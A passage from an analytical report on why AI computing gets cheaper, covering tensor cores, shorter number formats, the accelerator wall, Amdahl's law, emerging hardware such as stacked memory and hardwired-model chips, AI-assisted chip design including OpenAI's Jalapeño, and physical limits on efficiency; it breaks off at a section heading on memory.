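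Larger instructions save energy because a chip has to fetch and decode every instruction, and fetch the numbers it applies to, before doing any arithmetic. In the 2023 talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, put this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a simple 16-bit multiply-and-add. A matrix instruction does about 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead, so the overhead is only roughly a quarter of the energy used for arithmetic. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save little, so this source of gains is nearly used up too.

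Shorter numbers help because doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work of multiplying, both by hand and in a circuit. By Dally's figures, shortening whole numbers from 32 bits to 8 cuts the energy of a multiplication about 15-fold and the area of the circuit about 12-fold. A chip of the same size can therefore hold many more multipliers. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and less time to move.

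Epoch AI finds that tensor cores working on 16-bit numbers are, on average across chips, about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, they are about 13 times as fast on average, and 59 times as fast on Nvidia's H100.

Developers don't get such a gain as soon as a chip goes on sale. They first have to adapt their training methods, which can take years, as Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) shows. Software for a new chip also keeps improving. Nvidia says better software alone made its A100 up to 2.5 times as fast at training within two and a half years. A one-off step in hardware can therefore look like several years of faster growth.

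Estimates of how fast chips improve depend heavily on whether they include the gain from tensor cores. Epoch AI holds the number format fixed at 16 bits, treats tensor cores as an additional gain, and finds that chip speed grows 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine ordinary and tensor-core speeds in a single series for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, in which 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years, or grows about 62% a year. They argue that combining the two correctly describes the progress buyers saw, which seems fair as history. But the 62% is less suited to forecasting, because it includes the introduction of tensor cores, which can happen only once.

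### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or double about every 13 months. People call this Huang's law. Epoch AI found it a poor fit to GPUs in general, whose speed at 32-bit precision doubled only every 2.3 years. The law seems to fit Nvidia's AI chips better if each chip's speed is measured at the lowest numerical precision it supports.

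Dally used that kind of rating to claim a 1,000-fold gain in single-chip inference speed over ten years, from 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he updated the claim to 5,000-fold, based on Nvidia's B200, which reached 20,000 trillion. The table shows how he divides up the gains. It is Nvidia's own account and uses peak speeds.

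| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Larger instructions, including matrix units | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chip | none | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's version doubles a chip's rated speed, but only if at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. A developer whose model doesn't meet this condition gets half the advertised speed.

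Shorter numbers and larger instructions provided 77% of the thousandfold gain on a logarithmic scale, while better manufacturing provided only 13%. In earlier decades, chips got faster mainly because their transistors shrank.

The difference between the two columns shows what changed in the latest generation, from the H100 to the B200. The B200 uses a number format half as long and twice as much silicon. Better manufacturing added about 20% to its speed. Instructions and sparsity, which together had given a 25-fold gain, added nothing. Doubling the silicon makes a chip faster but doesn't obviously make computing cheaper, since the buyer pays for both halves. This helps to explain why a 5-fold gain in rated speed brought a much smaller gain in performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200, from the same generation as the B200, offers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar.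 That estimate also excludes the effect of the shorter format.

Nvidia expects the gains to continue. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's summary of the 2023 talk for the company's blog, reports that Dally was confident of further progress from simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better memory and communication circuits. In 2024 Dally suggested that such improvements could make hardware about ten times as efficient.

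Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter, and argue that counting the gains from shorter formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They have the stronger case, because Nvidia has already gone from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, which leaves only two more before the one-bit limit. Dally's other suggestions, such as storing numbers as logarithms so that multiplication becomes addition, don't face the same limit. But each would be a one-off improvement, and nobody knows how many of those remain.

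### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, tried to measure how much of the progress in specialised chips comes from better design and how much from better transistors. They first collected the specifications of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. From these they built a model of how fast a chip should be, given its transistor size, area, clock speed and power limit. They then divided the actual improvement between two chips by the improvement the model predicted:

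specialisation return = actual gain ÷ gain expected from the physical chip

If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one, and its transistors alone should have made it five times as fast, the return on better design is 2. A return of 1 means the designers used their transistors no better than before.

Bitcoin mining chips are a clear example of the gains from specialised design. Mining repeats one fixed computation, and miners moved from CPUs to GPUs, then to reprogrammable chips, and finally to custom chips that can do nothing else. The best custom chip was about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as the CPU miners started with. It was about 600 times as fast by the same measure as the worst custom chip, so the move from CPUs to custom chips, including the intermediate steps, accounts for roughly a factor of 1,000.

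Fuchs and Wentzlaff plot the later progress of custom chips, whose performance rose 510-fold in under four years. Better transistors contributed a factor of 307 and better design a factor of 1.7. The transistors improved so quickly because miners had started with old, cheap manufacturing processes and were catching up. At one point they moved from the 110-nanometre generation to the 28-nanometre generation in 15 months. By the end of the period they had nearly caught up, so the trend was a poor basis for extrapolation.

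The pattern was similar in other mature uses. GPU architectures had improved frame rates in video games 13-fold to 16-fold, while the return on design rose at most 1.6-fold. Chips for decoding video had become up to 64 times as fast, but the best ones used their transistors slightly less well than the baseline chip. Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that a new type of chip gives a one-time boost, after which most progress depends on transistors. A given calculation can be arranged on a given number of transistors in only so many ways, and designers find the best ones early. They argued that specialised chips will reach a limit, the "accelerator wall", when transistors stop improving.

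This seems to contradict Dally, who attributes most of Nvidia's gain to design and little to manufacturing. They disagree partly because Fuchs and Wentzlaff count any gain from fitting more transistors on a chip as physical, even if using those transistors took clever design. Another reason is that designers can use less precise numbers for neural networks, which tolerate rough arithmetic, but not for Bitcoin miners, which must compute their function exactly. Neural networks were also a young field. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the return on design had risen up to 6-fold in about four years on reprogrammable chips running image-recognition networks. They expected this to level off as the field matured, which fits the lack of new gains from instructions and sparsity in Nvidia's latest generation.

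Their numerical forecasts are weaker than their general argument. They estimated that chips running image-recognition networks would get only 2 to 3.4 times as fast before reaching the wall. This assumed that transistors would stop improving at the 5-nanometre generation, which manufacturers have since passed. The forecast also covered only one kind of chip and one kind of network, and used four years of data.

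### Speed against flexibility

A specialised chip gives up flexibility, which limits its potential buyers. *On the Basis of Brain* (Prytkova and Vannuccini, 2020) describes chip design as a trade-off between speed, energy efficiency and flexibility (the variety of software a chip can run). General processors carry out instructions in sequence, which lets them run almost any program. A neural network consists largely of operations that can run in parallel, and chips built for that work can run little else.

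Designing a chip is expensive, so a company needs a large market to recover the cost. For decades, chips that worked in parallel served only small markets such as avionics. Prytkova and Vannuccini argue that neural networks changed this because they were useful in so many industries. They suggest that either a manufacturer will combine general and specialised circuits in a single product that suits most buyers, or no chip will serve everyone and the industry will split into separate markets with their own designs.

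The market for AI chips has so far stayed mostly unified. Nvidia added tensor cores to a programmable GPU and still receives most of the money spent on AI chips. But Google and Amazon are large enough to design chips for their own data centres, so the market has partly split. If it split completely, each manufacturer would spread its design costs over fewer sales, and a breakthrough in one kind of chip would do less for buyers of other kinds.

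### Why a large gain on one chip shrinks

Even when a new chip really is ten times as good, computing as a whole gets cheaper by much less. One reason is that the chip may speed up only part of the work. If a fraction p of a job runs s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

If a chip runs 10 times as fast on the part of a job that took 80% of the original time, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of that time, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast chip could make the job only 5 times as fast, because the other 20% would still take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

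Moving data is often the part of a computation that doesn't speed up. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers on their GPU, the job took about 20 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent moving data on and off the card. (Their figure of 0.5% for the arithmetic's share of the time must be too low, since it implies a speed that graphics cards reached only much later.) They got their large speed-ups by keeping the model's parameters permanently on the card and sending training examples in big batches. On the first TPU, four of the six applications spent much of their time waiting for memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the chip the same memory as the K80 would have tripled its achieved speed without changing its arithmetic circuits.

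Chip designers have sped up arithmetic much more quickly than memory access. In the data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years, while the rate at which a chip can read its main memory doubles about every 3.3 years. After ten years at these rates, arithmetic would be about 127 times as fast and memory 8 times as fast. A job that originally spent 90% of its time on arithmetic and 10% on memory would run only 52 times as fast, and memory would take up 63% of its time. Programmers can reduce the time spent on memory somewhat by redesigning the calculation. Dally, Turakhia and Han, in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, note that algorithms for specialised chips often do extra arithmetic to read memory less.

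The other reason is that not all buyers switch to the new chip. If a chip that is ten times as cost-effective gets 10% of spending, and the other 90% still goes to older chips, the average dollar buys 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times as much computing as before.

Google's TPU v6e shows how little a new chip can change the average cost of computing. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 the chip offered 5.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. It accounted for 6% of spending on AI chips, and it raised the average performance per dollar of that spending from 2.04 to 2.27 times the H100's, an increase of 11%.

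Even that probably overstates the benefit to an ordinary buyer, because Epoch AI prices the TPU at its cost to Google, and other companies could not have bought the chips. If the chips cost twice as much, roughly what an outside customer might pay, they would raise the average by only about 5%.

A new chip's effect on the average cost of computing depends on both the share of work it speeds up and its share of spending. A chip that is ten times as fast for the same price on 80% of the work is about 3.6 times as fast overall. If it takes 10% of spending, it raises what the average dollar buys by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 3.6, or about 1.26. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, that equals about seven months of progress. A developer who could buy only the new chip would get the full 3.6-fold gain, equal to a little over three years of progress.

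## Which new kinds of hardware could make computing much cheaper?

Several kinds of hardware under development could make AI models much cheaper to run. The largest claimed gains, a thousandfold or more, are for chips built around a single finished model. These chips can't train new models. For training, the most plausible candidate is memory stacked directly on the processor, which would probably bring a much smaller gain.

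Most of the candidates try to reduce the energy used to move data, because arithmetic already uses little. AI Central's *Hardwired* estimates that AI chips spend roughly 90% of their energy moving data. If that is right, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save about 10% of the total, while halving the energy used to move data would save about 45%.

### Stacking memory on the processor

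Today's leading AI chips keep a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Vertical wires run through each stack. According to *Stratum* (2025), HBM is expensive because making these wires lowers manufacturing yields and joining the chips takes elaborate packaging. The alternative is to build the memory layers one on top of another on a single wafer, then press the wafer's copper contacts directly against those of the processor. Data then travel a much shorter distance, which saves time and energy, and the memory might cost less to make.

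*M3D-FLOW* (2026) reports that this kind of bonding allows up to 110,000 connections per square millimetre, or about 88 million on a large 800-square-millimetre chip, and can carry tens of terabytes a second. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new Jalapeño chip gets 15.4 terabytes a second from HBM. The bonding may therefore be only a few times faster than the newest conventional memory.

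Bonded memory would save energy too, but fetching a number would still take more energy than computing with it. At 0.3 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, fetching a 16-bit number takes about 5 to 14 picojoules. By Dally's figures, a 16-bit multiply-and-add uses about 1.5 picojoules, so chips would still have to use each number several times after fetching it.

Researchers have built stacked layers of transistors but not yet a large AI system from them. *200 mm Wafer-Scale Monolithic 3D Integration of Atomic Layer-Deposited Oxide Semiconductors* (2026) reports three types of transistor in stacked layers on whole wafers, with good measured performance. It also describes a four-layer accelerator for language models, but the accelerator's speed and efficiency are projections that the paper says should be checked with larger demonstrations.

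Heat and manufacturing faults are the main obstacles. The inner layers of a stack can't easily shed heat, and a fault in one layer can spoil the others. If each of four layers worked 90% of the time, only 66% of the stacks would work. *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) adds that stacking non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, shortens the wires but leaves most of that memory's other drawbacks. Designers would still need to combine several types of memory.

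Stacking could help training as well as inference because the processor stays programmable. It also doesn't require a new kind of model, which makes it easier to adopt than most of the other candidates.

### Computing inside the memory

A more radical design avoids moving the parameters at all. It uses a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing, and each cell stores a parameter as its conductance, or how easily it lets current through. The chip feeds in the input as voltages on the rows. The current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire:

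I_j = Σᵢ G_ij × V_i

Here V_i is the voltage on row i, G_ij is the conductance of the cell where row i meets column j, and I_j is the total current in column j. The grid multiplies the input by a whole matrix of parameters in one step.

However, electrical currents are less exact than digital numbers. Cells differ slightly from each other and drift over time, and the chip needs extra circuits to turn the output currents back into digital numbers. *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year roadmap for AI hardware (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), credits in-memory chips with the best energy efficiency available today, but says noise and drift remain largely unsolved in big grids.

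Size is another problem. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest programmable grids hold about a million parameters and the largest chips hold fewer than 100 million. A trillion-parameter model would need more than 10,000 such chips.

*3D-NAND-CIM* (2026), from IBM Research, describes a possible way past this limit. IBM bonded a layer of computing circuits to flash memory, the kind used in phones and solid-state drives, and reached a density of 4.8 million parameters per square millimetre. At that density, an 800-square-millimetre chip would hold nearly 4 billion parameters, and a trillion would fit on about three full-size wafers. But IBM reached this density in a concept device, and it doesn't show that a large model would run well on such hardware.

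Training on such hardware would be much harder than inference. Each training step changes most of a model's parameters, and flash memory is slow to write and wears out with use. IBM's design writes the parameters into memory before computing starts, which suits a model that has finished training.

### One model, one chip

If a model's parameters will never change, designers can build them into the circuit. The chip then needs no hardware for loading or rewriting them, and its arithmetic circuits become simpler. For example, a circuit can multiply a binary number by 5 by shifting it two places left, which multiplies it by 4, and adding the original number. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that replacing general multipliers with fixed ones of this kind reduces the area needed for multipliers by a factor of 4.85.

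Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has made such a chip. Its HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Three weeks after the launch, AI Central noted that nobody had published an independent test.

A GPU can serve many users at once, so a 74-fold gain in speed per user doesn't mean a 74-fold fall in cost. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives Taalas's claimed cost as 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with 20 to 49 cents on GPUs. The article calls this ten times cheaper, though the figures imply 27 to 65 times. Wright and colleagues describe the chip as about 10 times as fast as a GPU, using about a tenth of the power. These accounts differ too much to support a precise figure.

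Larger models will be harder to build into chips. According to Hardwareluxx's *Taalas HC1*, the HC1 is already close to the largest chip manufacturers can print in one piece. Taalas also had to shorten each parameter to 3 or 6 bits. A trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips of the same density, and they would have to pass intermediate results to each other.

Fixed parameters also remove only some of the data movement. A language model uses stored results from earlier tokens to choose each new one. Those results differ in every conversation, so the chip still has to write, store and fetch them.

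Researchers have claimed much larger gains for designs that have not been built. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a chip that encodes a model's parameters in the routes of its metal wires. The chip's estimated throughput is 5,555 times that of Nvidia's H100, and its estimated energy efficiency is 1,047 times as high. Wright and colleagues treat the efficiency figure as a prediction rather than a measurement.

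A fixed chip also becomes obsolete when its model does. Suppose a GPU stays useful for five years and a fixed chip for one. If the two cost the same, the fixed chip must produce five times as many tokens each year to match the GPU's hardware cost per token. Taalas tries to limit this problem by changing only two metal layers for each new model, which it says takes two months.

These chips can't replace GPUs for training, because training changes the parameters. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) adds that training is difficult even on less specialized fixed-function chips, because researchers keep changing their algorithms and number formats. Fixed chips might still help indirectly, for example by making distillation cheaper. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs for inference (AMD, 2026).

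### Computing with light

Light can do the multiplications and additions in a neural network. A beam's strength represents a number, a piece of material multiplies that number by a parameter by letting only a set fraction of the light through, and a detector adds up the beams that reach it. The light loses little energy on the way, but the lasers use power, and so do the circuits that convert electrical signals to light and back.

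Optical arithmetic could lower the smaller of the two main costs. Optical links between chips could lower the larger one, because light can carry a lot of data a long way without the losses of electrical wires. Chen and colleagues expect both technologies to matter in six to ten years. They list noise, calibration and integration with electronics as the main difficulties.

Wright and colleagues propose going further and storing a whole model in a block of glass. Tiny variations in the glass would bend the light and represent the parameters, with each parameter taking up about one cubic wavelength. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a trillion parameters would fit in a cubic centimetre. The researchers are also interested in models a million times larger, which a conventional computer would take 90 days to read once from memory at a terabit a second.

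The proposal rests on back-of-the-envelope calculations. The glass could only run a model that developers had already trained, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that a cheap way to run enormous models would be of little use if nobody could afford to train them.

### Brain-inspired and thermodynamic chips

Neurons in the brain communicate in brief pulses and use much less energy between them. Neuromorphic chips copy this with many small processors, each with its own memory, that do little until a pulse arrives. This saves energy when most of the processors are idle. Ordinary language models benefit less because they do a lot of arithmetic for every token. Networks that use pulses are also hard to train, because the usual method relies on small, smooth changes and a pulse either happens or doesn't.

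Thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise, which ordinary chips spend energy suppressing. Their basic component is a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which flips between 0 and 1 at random. The other bits influence how often it takes each value:

probability that the bit is 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is how much the energy of the whole system would fall if the bit changed from 0 to 1, measured in units of thermal energy. If d is zero, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If d is 3, it is 1 about 95% of the time. Programmers choose the energy function, and once the chip settles, low-energy combinations of bits appear most often. The chip's physics thus produces random samples from a complicated probability distribution.

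Some AI methods consist largely of such sampling, but most of the computation in today's language models is matrix multiplication. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) notes that programming methods for these devices have usually been limited to problems that the hardware expresses directly, and tries to widen that range by assembling larger programs from many small sampling steps. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (2026) describes a related type of machine that uses continuous values instead of bits. As the words "first hardware demonstration" suggest, the field is a long way from training a leading model.

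### Reversible and quantum computing

When a computer erases a bit, it must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A reversible computer could in principle go below this limit, because it never erases anything and can always work backwards from its output to its input.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit contributes little to the cost of AI today. A 16-bit multiply-and-add uses about 500 million times that minimum, yet erases far fewer than 500 million bits. A nearer prospect is circuits that recover electrical charge after each operation instead of losing its energy as heat. They waste less energy when they run slowly, but then the same work requires more chips, so reversible computing could cut electricity bills while raising hardware costs.

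Quantum computers use quantum bits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. For certain problems, programs can make the wrong answers cancel out and the right ones reinforce each other. But loading a huge set of ordinary data takes a long time, and measuring the bits gives only a small part of the information in their combined state. Nobody has shown that a quantum computer could train a large language model more cheaply. Chen and colleagues expect quantum processors to assist ordinary ones with optimisation, sampling and simulation. They name noise and limited scale as the obstacles.

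The table compares the candidates. The gain listed for Taalas is the company's own claim about its product, and most of the other gains are design figures or calculations.

| Hardware | Claimed gain | Who claims it | Workload | Training or inference | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stacked on processors | Tens of terabytes a second, at 0.3–0.88 picojoules per bit | *M3D-FLOW* | Work limited by memory | Both | Test wafers, with system performance projected |
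| Computing inside memory | 4.8 million parameters per mm² | *3D-NAND-CIM* | Matrix multiplication | Mainly inference | Concept device |
| One-model chip, already built | 74 times the H200's speed per user | Taalas | Llama 3.1 8B | Inference | Working chip |
| One-model chip, design only | 1,047 times the H100's energy efficiency | *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* | Large language model | Inference | Prediction |
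| Model stored in glass | Orders of magnitude in energy, speed and density | Wright and colleagues | Models of a trillion parameters or more | Inference | Rough calculation |
| Brain-inspired chips | No common figure | Various designers | Signals with long idle periods | Mainly inference | Research and specialist chips |
| Thermodynamic chips | Orders of magnitude less energy, as a goal | *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* | Random sampling | Either, for suitable models | Early hardware |
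| Reversible computing | Energy below the erasure limit, in principle | Physical theory | Any | Both, in principle | Small test circuits |
| Quantum computing | Faster solutions to certain problems | Theory and early experiments | Optimisation, sampling, simulation | Neither, for large language models | Small, noisy machines |

### A thousandfold gain by 2035?

*AI+HW 2035*, by Chen and colleagues, grew out of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. It predicts with high confidence that AI training and inference will become 100 times as efficient within five years, and with moderate confidence that they will become 1,000 times as efficient within six to ten. The 1,000-fold gain combines roughly 10-fold from better models and algorithms, 20-fold from silicon, and 5-fold from running whole systems more efficiently. On a logarithmic scale, models and algorithms contribute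 33% of the gain, silicon 43%, and systems 23%.

The 20-fold gain from silicon would not make hardware improve much faster than it does now. Spread over six to ten years, it is a gain of 35% to 65% a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year for chip performance per dollar. The comparison is loose because the roadmap measures energy efficiency, and a chip that uses less electricity may cost as much to buy. Still, the roadmap's headline figure seems to depart from past trends mainly because it multiplies several kinds of progress together.

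The systems part could come largely from keeping chips busier. Chen and colleagues say that deployed systems often run at only 5% to 20% of their capacity, and their ten-year goal is at least 60%. Reaching 60% would alone bring a 3-fold to 12-fold gain, but this could happen only once.

The prediction is expert opinion. The roadmap's graphs extrapolate the size and accuracy of AI models, and it gives no calculation behind the factors of 10, 20 and 5. Its main yardstick is "intelligence per joule", defined as useful capability or task performance per unit of energy, but it doesn't settle on a way to measure this. One list of ten-year goals includes a more than 100-fold improvement in energy efficiency, a much easier target than 1,000-fold. The authors include people who design chips at Nvidia, AMD and several start-ups. They know the field well, but they also have an interest in the extra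 research funding the roadmap recommends.

### Can AI design better chips?

The roadmap also assumes that AI will help design hardware, and chip companies already use it for this. In 2026, Dally described an Nvidia program that adapts the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process. The job used to take eight people about ten months, and the program does it overnight on one GPU. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to shorten the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks.

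OpenAI's Jalapeño is the most prominent recent example. OpenAI (2026) says it took the chip from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time from concept to tape-out at two to three years. But Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's laboratory, put the time from hiring the first team members to tape-out at about 16 months. That is probably the fairer figure to compare with the usual time, and it makes the project roughly twice as fast as usual instead of three or four times.

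It is also unclear how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI credits its own models, but also close collaboration between its software and hardware engineers and the expertise of its partner, Broadcom. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the models' effect on the schedule "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. When the companies announced the chip, Shilov (2026) complained in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that they had disclosed few details. Shan and colleagues accept that AI made a difference, but also credit generous spending, pragmatic decisions and a strong team. Nobody can separate these causes without a similar project that didn't use AI.

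More specifically, OpenAI says that AI assistance shrank one type of arithmetic circuit by 8% and the matrix circuits by 10%. Even if the whole chip had shrunk by 10% and its cost had fallen in proportion, that would equal only about three months of progress at 49% a year.

The finished chip seems competitive. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per unit of power than Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, and about as many per dollar. It did so without a common technique for speeding up inference that Nvidia's system was using. OpenAI supplied the numbers, though the reviewers watched some of the tests in person. Part of the chip's cost advantage comes from Broadcom's lower profit margin rather than from its design. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) also notes that the chip isn't meant for training.

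As with Jalapeño, the older dispute over AlphaChip, Google's program for arranging the blocks of a chip, is about what would make a fair comparison. Google reported in 2021 that AlphaChip matched or beat human engineers in under six hours. Outside researchers tried to reproduce the result and found that established methods often did better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped the program's preliminary training and used far less computing power.

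### Three feedback loops

As in Davidson's model, better chips could lead to better AI, which could design better chips. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes chip-printing machines. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and make more chips.

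Forethought expects the change from human-driven to AI-driven progress to be most sudden in software and least sudden in chip production, partly because software improvements take effect sooner. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and smaller software changes take less time. A new chip technology takes many months to reach factories and yield a stock of finished chips, and a new factory takes years to build.

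The other reason is that AI will probably automate some tasks before others. Software work is done entirely on computers, covers a fairly narrow range of tasks and has produced plenty of data for AI to learn from. Chip design is also done on computers, but the tasks are more varied and there is less public data. Chip production involves physical work, where AI would learn more slowly because each attempt takes longer.

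Forethought's interviewees also thought that an AI chip designer that thinks 100 times as fast as people might raise operations per dollar 1.5-fold to 4-fold over a year. Forethought equates this with hardware progress at two to four times the usual pace. Epoch AI's trend is already 49% a year, or about 1.5-fold, so Forethought's comparison fits that trend only if the gain comes on top of normal progress.

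A "perfect" GPU design might raise operations per dollar 10-fold to 100-fold or more. Forethought estimates that if this happened within two years, hardware would progress 4 to 14 times as fast as usual. The figure of 14 looks too high. A 100-fold gain is twice as many orders of magnitude as a 10-fold one, so if the smaller gain means progress at 4 times the usual pace, the larger means at most 8. Either gain would happen only once, because a perfect design could not be improved further. If operations per dollar otherwise grew 49% a year, the gain would bring forward about 6 to 12 years of progress.

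The argument for gradual change in hardware could be weaker if the software loop starts first, as Forethought expects. If that loop quickly produced much more capable AI, the AI might automate chip design and production all at once and find ways to shorten the delays. This would require the software loop to be powerful before any better chips arrive.

Much of the delay in the Jalapeño project comes after the design work. The team began in mid-2024 and finished the design in November 2025, but most of the planned production is due at the end of 2027, about three and a half years after the start. Even if AI had done all the design work in a month, the project would still have taken more than two years.

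Even then, new chips would take time to change the total computing power in use. If the installed total grows 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales of AI computing power do, 100 units today become 250 in a year, of which 150 are new. If every chip sold during that year were twice as powerful, at the same price and in the same numbers, the new chips would supply 300 units instead. The total would then be 400, which is 60% more than with the old design.

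## What could slow or reverse the fall in cost?

Computing could stop getting cheaper because chips approach the limits of physics, or because manufacturers can't make enough of them. Physical limits would probably slow progress gradually over the next decade or two. Shortages act much faster. In 2026, they made the same AI chip more expensive to rent than it had been a year earlier, though some customers could offset the increase by moving to a newer chip.

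### Why smaller transistors help less than before

When manufacturers halved a transistor's length and width, they could fit four in the space of one, and each used about a quarter as much power. A chip of the same size could do far more work without getting hotter. AI Impacts found that performance per watt doubled about every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but by 2015 the doubling time had grown to 2.5 years.

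*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains why wires are a large part of the problem. A chip uses energy to charge a wire each time it sends a signal, and the amount depends on the wire's length and the voltage. Smaller transistors don't reduce the energy needed per millimetre of wire, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. Engineers can't lower the voltage much further either, because low-voltage circuits waste more energy through leaking current.

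Transistors are also shrinking more slowly. Neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart in what manufacturers call the 3-nanometre generation. An industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that this distance will fall to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the spacing shrank equally in both directions, a chip of the same size would hold only 1.6 times as many transistors.

The forum post *The pace of progress, 4 years later* is more optimistic. It argues that recent progress in shrinking transistors has been stronger than its author expected, and that claimed limits often understate how small and densely packed transistors could get. Both views could be right, since the roadmap predicts what the industry will do, which may be much less than physics allows.

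### How far current technology can go

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates that the fastest GPUs will reach a limit of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. In data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all progress in speed. Epoch AI extended both trends until transistors reached a minimum size, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and designers could no longer build cores from fewer transistors. The median dates for these limits were 2030 and 2033.

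Nvidia's RTX 4090 already reaches 8.3 × 10¹³, so the model allows a further gain of at most 12-fold. But the model omits tensor cores, shorter number formats and stacked chips, and the first two have provided most of the recent gains in AI chips. It is therefore more useful for estimating when transistors will stop shrinking than when AI hardware will stop improving.

The study also contains little about cost. In comments on its forum version, *predicting gpu performance*, the researchers said they had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate. They give a figure of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, but this seems to leave out the price of the chip, because a GPU at the limiting speed would perform about that many operations in total over three years. If the GPU cost $10,000, the figure would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ per dollar.

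For energy, Ho and colleagues estimated how little a conventional chip could use for each operation:

energy per operation = N × (Q + C × L × V²)

N is the number of transistors that switch during the operation, each of which also charges one wire. Q is the energy lost in each switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the wire's average length in metres, and V is the voltage. The energy used by wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would cut that energy to a quarter.

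None of these minimum values is known precisely. The range for N alone runs from 30 to 3,000. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values, and their central estimate of the maximum efficiency was about 200 times that of Nvidia's H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be as small as 40-fold or as large as 1,000-fold. GPU efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

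The estimate doesn't cover optical, reversible or in-memory computing. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the total possible gain at about a millionfold if chips approach the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

A limit on energy efficiency also limits how far the cost of computing can fall, because electricity is part of that cost. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chips were free, computing would become only 11 times cheaper. If they were also 200 times as energy-efficient, it would become about 2,300 times cheaper. Costs would reach that floor in about 19 years if the amount of computing per dollar grew 49% a year.

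This hardly affects forecasts for the next five years, but it does affect forecasts that extend late into the century. An H100 running at half its peak speed for five years provides about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per dollar, including electricity. Multiplying that by 2,300 gives about 5 × 10²¹. The ceiling in Cotra's forecast is 10²⁴, nearly 200 times higher. Reaching it would take much cheaper electricity, numbers with fewer bits, or a different kind of hardware.

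### Why memory limits AI chips

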